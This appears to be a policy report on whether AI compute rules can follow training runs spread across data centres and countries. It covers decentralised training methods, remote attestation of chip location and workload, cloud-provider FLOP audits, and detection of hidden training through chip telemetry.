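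In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates data centres that are far apart. In decentralised training, many contributors lend their machines and nobody is in overall charge. A company with its own data centres can buy fast links between them, while volunteers mostly have to use the ordinary internet.

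### Why the chips normally sit together

Training a language model means repeating one step many thousands of times. In each step, the accelerators process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, a list of numbers giving the direction and size of the adjustment each parameter needs. To save time, engineers run several copies of the model at once, a method called data parallelism. Each copy processes part of the batch, the accelerators average the copies' gradients, and every copy makes the same adjustment. The copies stay identical only if they exchange gradients at every step.

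A large model also doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide each copy among many chips, which exchange intermediate results several times within a training step. Multi-site runs usually keep that traffic inside a site, but even there it reduces efficiency as runs grow. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with the technology of the time, moving data would make a three-month run inefficient beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

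Suppose train-7 has 1 trillion parameters, each number in the gradient takes 2 bytes, and a step takes 10 seconds. One exchange between Virginia and Malaysia is then

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes = 16 trillion bits,

and an exchange at every step needs

16 trillion bits ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits a second.

That is 16 times the capacity of the 100-gigabit link that could carry train-7's checkpoint in 19 minutes. It is also enough only if the accelerators can keep working during the exchange. If they have to wait, and the company wants to lengthen the run by no more than 5 per cent, each exchange has to finish in half a second, which requires 32 terabits a second. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic carries about 200 terabits a second in total.

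If the two sites exchange results only once every 500 steps, or about every 83 minutes, they need far less:

16 trillion bits ÷ 5,000 seconds = 3.2 gigabits a second.

The bandwidth needed rises somewhat with the number of sites. In a common method that passes data around a ring, traffic is proportional to 2(n − 1)/n, where n is the number of sites. This factor is 1 for two sites and 1.5 for four, so four sites would need 4.8 gigabits a second, compared with 3.2 for two. The 150-millisecond round trip between Virginia and Malaysia hardly matters when the sites communicate every 83 minutes.

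The difficulty is that the copies of the model diverge, because each site trains its own copy for 500 steps without receiving the other sites' results.

### How DiLoCo recombines the copies

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted a method from federated learning, which trains one model on data held in many places. Their algorithm repeats this cycle:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters, θ.
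2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimiser. In the main experiment H was 500.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters, θᵢ, from the starting ones. The difference captures everything its copy learned in those 500 steps.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them. With k sites, the average is Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
5. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ.
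6. Every site loads the new θ and starts again.

If a parameter starts at 10, it might be 9.0, 9.2, 8.8 and 9.4 at four sites after 500 steps. The average drop is 0.9, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 9.1. DiLoCo's outer optimiser uses Nesterov momentum, which also takes earlier rounds into account. If the parameter has been falling for several rounds, it may end up below 9.1. Douillard and colleagues found that Nesterov momentum worked much better than simple averaging.

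The DiLoCo paper reports a test of the method on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight workers that each stood for a separate group of chips. DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower means the model predicts text better), against 15.30 for conventional training with the same time and computing power, and it communicated 500 times less. Conventional training with eight times as many updates reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. When DiLoCo's workers exchanged updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9 per cent.

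Their largest model had 400 million parameters, so the result didn't show whether the method would work at a useful scale. The method also becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one worker to eight in later experiments was equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 workers would need about six times as many operations as a single cluster to produce an equally good model.

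### Models trained over long distances

The start-up Prime Intellect used the method at a larger scale. Its *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes the first globally trained language model with 10 billion parameters. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained a model seven times as large over the internet and let anyone with suitable hardware join. A month later, a Google team published *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), which describes a run spread across the United States.

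| | INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Covenant-72B (March 2026) | Decoupled DiLoCo (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 72 billion | 12 billion |
| Where it ran | Up to 14 nodes, with 112 H100s in total | Up to 20 participants at once, each with at least 8 B200s | 8 groups of chips in four US regions |
| Links | Ordinary internet | 500 megabits a second down, 110 up | 2 to 5 gigabits a second |
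| Full exchange | Every 100 steps | Every 30 steps | Every 24 steps, one piece at a time |
| Speed | Computing about 82% of the time | Computing about 94.5% of the time | About as fast as in one data centre |

Efficiency depends on more than the time spent computing, because the model may learn less from each operation when its copies have drifted apart. INTELLECT-1 was a weak model. In tests by Lidin and colleagues, it correctly answered 32.7 per cent of the questions on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 41.7 per cent for Meta's smaller Llama 2 7B.

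Covenant-72B did much better. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text. It was behind on some other tests, and the two models learned from different data, so this isn't a clean comparison of training methods. The result shows that a widely scattered run can produce a competent model, but Llama 2 dates from 2023, which puts Covenant-72B about three years behind the leading companies.

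Lidin and colleagues reduced the traffic by a factor of more than 146. Each participant sends only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update, rounds them to 2 bits each, and saves what it left out for later rounds. The link speeds they give are hard to reconcile with their timings. A compressed update is about 2 gigabytes and would take about 145 seconds to upload at 110 megabits a second, yet the whole exchange took 70 seconds on average. Those speeds may apply to each accelerator, in which case a participant with eight of them needed about 4 gigabits a second. A small data centre could have such a connection, but most households could not.

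Google's run had connections of about that speed. Douillard (2026) says in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that data centres can get them from existing internet connections. The run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links, but the team acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat contrived, because a company planning a conventional run would have bought more bandwidth. The evidence on model quality is stronger. In separate experiments with models of up to 9 billion parameters, the method roughly matched conventional training. The largest model averaged 68.0 per cent on text tests, against 67.8 per cent for its conventionally trained counterpart, and 55.3 per cent against 56.2 per cent on tests with images.

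Google designed its new version mainly to survive breakdowns. Each group of chips keeps training without waiting for the others, and a central program combines updates from whichever groups are ready. When the team simulated failures that removed entire groups, the rest kept training. This could weaken a government's power to stop a run that crosses borders. If Malaysia closed its site, train-7 would slow down but could continue in Virginia with a complete copy of the model. The company would also take a risk, because every host country's police and spies would have a complete copy within reach. That may be a strong reason to keep a valuable model in countries the company trusts.

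Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is even easier to spread out. The model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the training process makes the successful ones more likely. Distant machines can produce attempts using a copy of the model that is a few steps old. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way over an open global network. Epoch AI says that more than 800 nodes took part and that the machines producing attempts used four times as much computing power as those updating the model. A limit on training at each site might miss most of that work, because a machine that only produces attempts runs the model without changing it. Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster to train INTELLECT-3, the model's larger successor.

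### Fast fibre between large sites

A rich company can avoid DiLoCo's loss of quality by buying enough bandwidth to exchange gradients at every step. In *multicluster training*, a collection of company statements, Google describes training Gemini across multiple sites, and OpenAI confirms that it trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Neither company has published the distances. Microsoft says the network linking its AI data centres can carry up to 400 terabits a second.

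Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. It also sketches a system with 23 sites in the eastern United States, 4,800 kilometres of fibre and 10 gigawatts of power. The sites would exchange gradients at every step, which would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

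That design would not work across an ocean, because training its 72-trillion-parameter model takes 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic MAREA cable. Malaysia and Singapore could share a run over dedicated fibre, as two American states could. Malaysia and Virginia would probably need something like DiLoCo, in which sites exchange updates much less often. If two sites training the same model exchanged updates every 500 steps, they would need only about half a terabit a second.

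Power is the main reason to split a run, since few places can supply several gigawatts to one customer. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join such clusters across regions. Smaller customers can already buy a similar service. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes one that presents two data centres 83 kilometres apart as one logical cluster.

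### Limits on a site and limits on a run

Suppose a rule capped the training at any one site at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a company wanted to train a model with 10^26. Training uses only part of an H100's 10^15 operations a second. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) gives 38 to 43 per cent for Meta's Llama 3. At 40 per cent, one H100 running for 90 days does

10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP,

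so the run needs about 32,000 of them. At a single site it would be twice the limit. With 8,000 chips at each of four sites, every site would do 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, half of what the rule allows.

Even with DiLoCo's loss of efficiency, every site would still be under the limit. If training at eight sites takes 1.5 times as much compute, and the loss grows steadily with each doubling of the number of sites, training at four takes about 1.3 times as much. The company would then need 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP to get an equally good model, or about 3.3 × 10^25 at each site. The run would take 42,000 chips instead of 32,000, or about four more weeks on the same 32,000. Google's results suggest that the true loss could be smaller.

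If the company had 32,000 free chips at each site in turn, it wouldn't need a special training method. It could train in the first country for 22 days, send the checkpoint to the second, train there for another 22 days, and so on. Each site would again do a quarter of the work.

A regulator could lower the limit, but a cap of 10^25 FLOP would only spread the same run over ten or more sites, and it would affect many more data centres. The regulator would also have to define what counts towards the limit. If all training at a site counted, a cloud company with 32,000 H100s could reach 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 45 days by running thousands of small, unrelated jobs. If only the work on one model counted, the regulator would need to know which jobs belonged to that model, and could then just as well limit the model's total.

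A limit on the whole run, like the EU's threshold, still applies to all 10^26 FLOP. If DiLoCo wastes some of the computation, the total rises to 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, so splitting the run takes the company further over the limit. To detect this, someone has to add up the computation at all four sites.

### What a large site gives away

When a run is divided, each site still uses enough electricity for its supplier to notice. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so 32,000 of them need about 45 megawatts, and each of the four sites, with 8,000, needs about 11. Kryś and colleagues equate 100 megawatts with the demand of around 80,000 households, so each site would use as much as about 9,000. But the electricity company would see an ordinary medium-sized data centre, and couldn't tell from the meter whether the chips were training one quarter of a large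 model or serving a bank.

The largest sites are much more conspicuous. Rojas (2026), in *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips*, describes a building longer than three football fields that uses more electricity than a small city. A company can't hide such a site from anyone with satellite images. The links between sites also leave evidence. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cites an analyst's claim that Microsoft alone has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion. A company that leases buildings, buys power and rents fibre in four countries deals with many people who could notice that the sites are linked.

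Most companies would also rather not split their runs. Each added link can fail, and each site needs its own permits and skilled staff. Epoch AI expects companies to build the biggest single sites they can get power for, and to spread a run across sites only when they have no better option. Transformer draws a similar conclusion from companies' push for giant data centres despite the difficulty of powering them.

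Volunteer networks are much further from the frontier. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that their largest completed runs had used about a thousandth of the computing used for xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B used roughly 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, still about a thousandth of the computing used for a model released in 2025. The computing used in volunteer runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends held, volunteer runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers can gather enough chips and thinks they are unlikely to catch up this decade.

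This evidence comes from a period with no limits on large sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect large runs to stay in a few big data centres without restrictions, but to become smaller and more scattered if an international agreement bans them. A cap on each site would give companies a reason to pay for splitting runs, which they now avoid. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that developers could exceed proposed thresholds by splitting runs, at a higher cost, and recommends chip tracking and whistleblower programmes in response.

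*The Closing Window* (2026) considers monitoring smaller clusters, but warns that this would make tracking more difficult and intrusive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that large runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. It also cites a broader objection from a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would take unrealistic control over all such systems. This objection is stronger against policing every small cluster than against controlling advanced accelerators, because few companies make them and a large run needs tens of thousands.

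Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend focusing on the chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant, because the new methods change where the chips can be without reducing the number needed. A company that wanted 8,000 H100s in each of four countries would still have to get all 32,000 past the export authorities.

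## What would have to be attested for a rule to follow a job?

A ping can place an accelerator in Malaysia but gives no information about the chip's work. A rule meant to apply to train-7 wherever it runs needs a fuller statement:

*This chip, within this distance of this landmark server, at this time, is running this software on this job for this customer.*

Hardware can supply good evidence about the chip, the distance, the time and the software. Engineers are still drafting standards that would link this evidence to a particular job, and no hardware can establish who the customer is.

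### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets a machine give evidence about itself to someone far away. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published a general design for it. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define three main roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, the verifier checks it, and the relying party uses the verifier's result to decide, for example, whether to let the machine onto a network. For train-7, the attester could be a server full of accelerators in Malaysia, the verifier an auditor, and the relying party a service that holds the key to the model's encrypted weights.

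Evidence about software consists mainly of measurements. A measurement is usually a hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. When the machine starts up, permanent code in its hardware measures the bootloader, the small program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then measures the core of the operating system, which can in turn measure an application. Each layer records the next one's hash before running it, so a tampered operating system can't erase the record of its own tampering.

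The device key lets the verifier check where the measurements came from. It has a secret half, which stays in the chip, and a public half. When the manufacturer makes the chip, it signs a certificate for the public half. A full check then goes like this:

1. The verifier sends the machine a new random number.
2. The machine collects its measurements and signs them, together with the random number, using the device key.
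3. The verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate, the chip's signature and the random number.
4. The verifier compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
5. The verifier signs a result and gives it to the relying party, which decides what to do.

As in the ping, the random number stops an operator from reusing an old answer. *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines a standard format for attestation messages and requires such a number to have at least 64 unpredictable bits (about 18 billion billion possibilities). But the number proves only that the signature is new. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the machine may have recorded the signed values long before, and that its state may change just after signing. The result therefore needs an expiry time.

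The manufacturer's certificate also doesn't show that a chip is allowed to be where it is, because a smuggled accelerator has a genuine certificate too. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to let its own laptops onto its network, but not every healthy laptop from the same maker. An export regulator would similarly need a register of which chips it had licensed for which sites.

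A large training job involves many attesters. With eight accelerators in each server, train-7's 1,024 accelerators need 128 servers, and each server also has a main processor and network cards that run their own software. One component can collect evidence from the others and pass it on, but in the format that Lundblade and colleagues define, claims about a machine don't automatically apply to the components inside it. If a server reports that its debugging tools are off, the verifier can't assume the same about an accelerator in that server. This matters because debugging tools can let an engineer read or change a running program's memory.

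### A signed location can still be false

The same format has a location field in which the machine has to give its latitude and longitude but can leave out their accuracy and the time of the measurement. The position may be hours old. Lundblade and colleagues set no minimum level of security for the field. A server in Malaysia could copy coordinates for Virginia from a settings file, sign them with a genuine device key and produce a valid message.

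A ping is better evidence because the landmark server measures the delay itself. So in a statement for a regulator, the landmark server's operator should attest to the location, and the chip should contribute only its signed reply.

The most detailed proposal for combining location with evidence about software comes from a group that includes engineers at JPMorgan Chase, Intel and Oracle. Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile*, argue that neither kind of evidence is enough alone, since an untampered machine could be in the wrong country and a tampered one could lie about where it is. Their design uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in the server. The TPM signs the server's start-up measurements together with a hash of seven items:

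H(TPM's public key, sensor's identity, location data, privacy setting, random number, time, hash of the agent)

The agent is a program on the server that helps give each job its identity. If an operator later replaces the Malaysian coordinates with Virginian ones, the hash no longer matches the one the TPM signed. The operator also can't attach an old location to a new software check.

This protects the location data only after a sensor has supplied it. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that if someone fools the sensor, a TPM will sign the false coordinates. They give their highest rating to combining authenticated satellite signals, an independent estimate from the mobile network and checks for suspicious jumps in position. That combination would suit a small outdoor site better than an accelerator deep inside a data centre, where satellite signals may not arrive. Their design could accept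 timing measurements such as the ping, but they leave the details to later documents.

For machines in a public cloud, the location would typically come from the cloud provider's record of the region. The demonstration software can also fall back on a configuration file. In both cases the TPM would be signing little more than a region label, which is the kind of evidence the scheme is supposed to replace.

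The proposal has no official standing so far. Slides for an IETF meeting include a request for the attestation working group to adopt it as a future standard. The current version expires on 15 December 2026 unless it is renewed.

### How true statements can mislead

Suppose a rule requires train-7 to stay in Virginia, and its operator sends the regulator four documents:

- A landmark server in Virginia timed a signed reply from an accelerator and found that it was within 100 kilometres.
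- A verifier confirmed that an accelerator was running approved training software.
- The control plane's log shows that train-7 ran all day.
- The cloud provider confirmed that train-7 belongs to an American company.

All four can be true while train-7 runs in Malaysia. The landmark server may have located an idle accelerator in Virginia, while the verifier checked a different one in Malaysia. The regulator would be wrong to assume that the documents described the same chip. Birkholz and colleagues require a secure link between evidence and the environment it describes, so that nobody can trick a verifier with evidence from a more trustworthy machine.

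Including the chip's identity in each document would stop this trick, but the documents could still describe different times. If the landmark server located the chip at 9 a.m. and the verifier checked its job at 5 p.m., train-7 could have run elsewhere for most of the day, since its checkpoint can cross the ocean in minutes.

To close both gaps, the accelerator would have to use the same device key and the same random number to answer the ping and sign the software evidence, and the signed message would have to identify the job. Measuring the software during the ping would delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, so the accelerator could prepare its measurements beforehand and include only their hash in the timed reply.

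### Who can vouch for each part

| Part of the statement | Who can vouch for it | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| This chip | The manufacturer | Device keys and certificates | A complete register of licensed chips |
| Within this distance of this landmark | The landmark server's operator | Timed, signed replies | A large network of landmarks, and a standard for including their timings in attestation evidence |
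| At this time | The verifier | Random numbers and expiry times | An agreed maximum age for a result |
| Running this software | The hardware that measures it, and the publisher that supplies the correct hashes | Measurements at start-up | An up-to-date list of approved training software |
| On this job | The service that issues the job's credentials | Draft standards | A finished standard, and a way to recognise a renamed job |
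| For this customer | The cloud provider | Know-your-customer checks | Any way for hardware to detect a false customer |

An H100 can respond to a ping but may not be able to provide the rest of the evidence, because Nvidia's signed reports are said to require a newer chip.

Software is harder to approve than it looks in the table. AI companies change their training code constantly, and every edit produces a new hash. The same program can also train a harmless model or a forbidden one, depending on its data and settings. A regulator could more easily approve the lower layers, such as the firmware, the operating system and the agent, and rely on them to report which job is running.

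That still requires a trustworthy link between the agent and the job, which Krishnan and colleagues leave out of their proposal. Other IETF drafts address parts of this problem. Reddy and Ritz (2026) distinguish between identifying a program that contacts another over the network and establishing whether it can be trusted. IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) covers identification and defines credentials that bind a program's identity to a key.

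Such a credential isn't necessarily tied to a place. An IETF (2026) draft on "transitive attestation" explains that a credential often works on any machine, so it can be stolen in one jurisdiction and used from another. The draft is meant to extend trust in a machine to the programs running on it. Slides for another IETF meeting go further and propose a certificate that combines a hash of the program's code with the identities of the host machine and its location sensor.

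These proposals would still need some adapting for a training run. Train-7 is one job spread over 1,024 accelerators, and it has to keep its identity when it stops in one country and restarts in another. An engineer could also avoid a rule attached to the job's name by submitting train-7's checkpoint as train-8 and requesting a new credential. A rule attached to the model's weights would be harder to avoid this way.

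Hardware cannot attest to who the customer is. Lundblade and colleagues specify that an "entity" in their format is never a person or an organisation. A machine can attest to the hardware and software behind a website, but not to the company that runs it. A cloud provider could sign a statement of who owns train-7, and the accelerators could include it in their evidence. But if that customer had sold its login details, the evidence would name the wrong customer even though every signature was genuine.

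It is easier to establish who has the hardware. Intel has designed a signed record of who physically possesses a machine, which Krishnan and colleagues suggest combining with their own evidence. This could help BIS apply its rule on where a chip's owner is headquartered, but not its rule on who rents the chip. Krishnan and colleagues also suggest letting support staff work on a system only after they prove they are in an approved area. The Pentagon could use such a check on the engineers who maintain its cloud systems, although an engineer who passes could still carry out instructions from someone elsewhere.

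Even an accurate location has to be matched to a jurisdiction before a legal rule can be applied to it. Krishnan and colleagues leave open who would decide which area on a map belongs to which jurisdiction, on what authority, and who would keep the map current. These questions hardly matter for a site in the middle of Virginia, but they could matter for one near a disputed border, or for a rule whose list of forbidden destinations changes.

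### Moving train-7 under the scheme

Suppose train-7's owner encrypts its checkpoints and leaves the key with a key store, a service that releases keys only under agreed conditions. Its policy allows approved sites in Virginia and Malaysia. The move from Virginia then goes like this:

1. The control plane stops train-7 and sends the encrypted checkpoint to Malaysia.
2. The key store stops renewing the Virginia servers' access, and their last attestation result expires.
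3. Each Malaysian server creates a temporary pair of keys and asks for the model's key. It sends new evidence about its software and the job, and its accelerators answer a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur.
4. The verifier checks this evidence. The operator can't reuse the Virginia result, because it contains different device keys, a different location and an old random number.
5. If every check succeeds, the key store encrypts the model's key so that only the servers that passed can open it. They decrypt the checkpoint and train-7 continues.

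If a check fails, the Malaysian site has 14 terabytes it can't read. The control plane can still point the name "train-7" to new machines in seconds, but those machines can't do the work until someone outside the control plane agrees.

Engineers are developing similar arrangements for ordinary cloud software. In an IETF (2026) draft on workload credentials, the control plane gives a job an encrypted key, and a separate key store supplies what is needed to decrypt it only after attestation. An attacker who took over the control plane could send a job to the wrong country but couldn't give it a working credential. Novak (2026) proposes issuing ordinary certificates and access tokens only to programs that pass attestation. Existing services could accept these credentials without being modified, which would make the idea much easier to adopt.

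Once a server has decrypted the weights, something has to stop its operator from copying them. Confidential computing does this by running a program in a protected part of the hardware whose memory the operator can't read. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that Nvidia's H100 supports this for a single accelerator, using circuits that encrypt data passing between it and the rest of the server. They expected jobs on several accelerators to need similar protection on the direct links between chips. The scheme also relies on the approved software in Virginia to erase its copy of the key when train-7 leaves.

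The right expiry time depends on the purpose of the rule. If train-7's 1,024 accelerators were H100s running at 40 per cent efficiency, they would do about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP in a day, or about 0.35 per cent of the EU's threshold of 10^25. A daily check would therefore find a run in the wrong country long before the run reached that threshold. Krishnan and colleagues allow longer "leases" where connections are unreliable, so that a network fault would not halt the work.

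A daily check would be far too slow to prevent theft. If the software protection failed, someone could send the 2 terabytes of 16-bit weights over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in less than three minutes. To protect a secret model, the key store has to make the right decision before it releases the key.

Withholding keys works best when the model's owner wants to obey the rule. It protects the owner from a dishonest data centre, and it stops a scheduler from sending the model abroad by mistake. An owner who wanted to break the rule could keep an unencrypted copy. A forbidden laboratory could also start training a new model. Its weights would begin as random numbers, so there would be no secret to withhold.

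A regulator would need control over the chips themselves to stop that laboratory. O'Gara and colleagues describe "offline licensing", in which an accelerator works only with a licence from a regulator and needs a new one after a set amount of computation. This would apply to new training runs as well as existing models, but it would give the regulator something close to the kill switch that Nvidia opposes.

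### Trusting the manufacturer and the verifier

The scheme depends on the manufacturer certifying only genuine device keys. If someone compromised that process in the factory, they could forge evidence for chips that don't exist. Manufacturers can reduce the risk by having each chip generate its own key pair, so that the private key never leaves the chip. Birkholz and colleagues note that the manufacturer would still need to stop an attacker from submitting their own key for certification.

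Relying on Nvidia's certificates seems acceptable for US export controls, because BIS already has legal power over the company. An agreement between the United States and China would be harder, because China would have to accept certificates from an American company and might suspect that the US government could get false ones.

Whoever runs the verifier decides which software, sites and expiry times are acceptable, so an operator that ran its own verifier could approve anything. Nvidia has the technical knowledge, but it would be judging customers it wants to keep. A US agency would have less of a conflict, although foreign companies might not want it to see their software. An independent auditor looks like the best compromise. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party could first require the verifier to attest to its own software, which would help detect a hacked verifier but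 not a biased one.

An auditor could also limit how much each government learns. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the operator sends its evidence to the verifier and receives a signed result to show to others. The same result could satisfy BIS, a Malaysian regulator and a customer without revealing the evidence to any of them. Keeping the evidence private matters because it can expose out-of-date firmware, which would help an attacker choose a target. O'Gara and colleagues also worry that poorly designed checks could reveal trade secrets or help governments watch their citizens.

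Some privacy methods would conflict with export control. Direct anonymous attestation lets a machine prove that it belongs to a large group of genuine devices without revealing which one, so BIS couldn't match the chip to its licence. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a machine is inside an approved area without giving its exact position, would fit better. Krishnan and colleagues support these proofs but consider them unnecessary for data centres whose addresses are already known.

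### Secure hardware and chips outside the scheme

Scher and Thiergart warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to resist attacks by well-resourced states. They think physical access can often make up for this, for example by letting inspectors install cameras to check that no chips leave a site. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant processor in less than two years, then add it to existing accelerators. Weaker protection may be enough against a commercial cloud company, which would risk losing its chip supply if caught cheating.

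*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a chip's location, checking its work and making its hardware resist tampering as three separate open problems. Attesting the full statement about train-7 requires progress on all three.

Even perfect attestation would cover only the machines that take part. Valid evidence that 1,024 accelerators are in Virginia and working on train-7 reveals nothing about another thousand that never respond to a challenge. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could report some of its training and conceal the rest. It could use smuggled accelerators, older ones that can't produce the evidence, or chips from a manufacturer outside the scheme. A regulator can refuse work from machines without attestation, but valid statements from some machines don't show that no others were involved.

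## Can the amount and kind of computing be checked across sites?

California's threshold of 10^26 operations applies to a total, so attesting to what each accelerator is doing isn't enough. Someone also has to add up the work at every site, recognise that it belongs to one model, and find any unreported chips.

### Adding up four providers' records

A cloud provider can estimate how much computing a customer has used with one multiplication:

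FLOP = peak speed of one accelerator × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. In the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run on 32,000 H100s, suppose the company rents 8,000 chips from each of four providers for 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the formula gives about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for each provider.

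| Site | Name on the account | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | The company | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Malaysia | Its Malaysian subsidiary | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Japan | A research partner | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Brazil | A reseller of computing time | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| All four sites | The real customer | 10^26 |

Each provider could accurately report its own share of the computing, and a regulator reading the reports separately would see four customers, each at a quarter of the threshold. To find the total of 10^26, someone has to combine the records and work out that all four names stand for one company. Linking the names requires know-your-customer checks, which shell companies can defeat.

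The total also depends on utilisation, which providers can't always measure. If they assumed 30 per cent when the job achieved 40, the four records would add up to only 7.5 × 10^25. A limit written in chip-hours would remove the need to estimate utilisation, but the regulator would have to adjust it each time a faster chip came out.

Avellar and Grunewald propose "compute provisioning audits" to collect these figures:

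1. The provider gathers its allocation logs and billing records for each customer, with power or utilisation data if it has them.
2. It calculates each customer's FLOP with the formula above.
3. It adds up the customer's jobs and compares the total with the chip-hours it billed.
4. It reports the result twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor.

Twice a year is slow for this purpose. A 90-day run that began just after one report could finish three months before the next.

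The audits would also need a platform on which providers share information, much as banks share signs of fraud. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) compares splitting a run among providers to "structuring", in which money launderers break up a large sum. It considers such splitting relatively easy to detect within one provider and much harder across several, but estimates that a customer would need more than ten providers to stay below a threshold. The number depends on the reporting threshold the regulator sets. If providers reported only customers who passed 10^26 FLOP, the company could avoid being reported by splitting this run among four providers. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would need more than ten, each with about 3,000 spare H100s.

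Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as novel, because nobody uses them yet, and as relatively invasive, because auditors need some access to a provider's systems. They rate effectiveness as medium, meaning a sophisticated actor could get round the audits. These ratings are the researchers' judgement and aren't based on tests. Without the shared platform, a medium rating seems too high for any customer who can afford several providers.

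A customer's total also includes computing that isn't training. A company that runs a popular chatbot could use 10^26 FLOP answering questions (inference) without training anything, so a rule on training needs a way to distinguish training from inference.

### Telling training from other work

When a model answers a question, data passes through it in one direction. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then updates the parameters. Training therefore uses about three times as much computation as answering does for the same amount of text, and the timing of its passes and updates affects how much power the chip draws.

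*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that uses this difference. Once a second, it reads nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use, and compares the readings with labelled examples. The researchers then spent five rounds trying to defeat it with 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. After each round, they retrained it on the new disguises.

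The counters are enough for a cloud provider that suspects a customer, because the provider controls the machines. But an operator that is itself under suspicion could report false readings. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari assume that secure hardware would protect the counters, sign the readings and check the monitoring software.

A verifier could instead measure the chip from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current in five-second samples. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but trained the software only on the current pattern of the operator's declared work, rather than teaching it to recognize AI training. The software raised an alarm when the current departed from that pattern.

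| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware tested | 9 chip models, up to 8 chips at once | One H200 | One H200 |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | Caught all 188 hidden training episodes |
| Hardest disguise, when new to the software | 43–87% detected | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | At least 99.9% of samples detected |
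| False alarms | 3.06% of samples | No single rate | One in 8.8 hours |

In the first two studies, the disguise that was hardest to detect used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters. The operator hid brief LoRA updates among long stretches of inference. LoRA works well for adapting an existing model but poorly for training a new one from scratch. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried also cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a company hiding the 32,000-chip run would need about 45,000 to 100,000 chips to finish on time.

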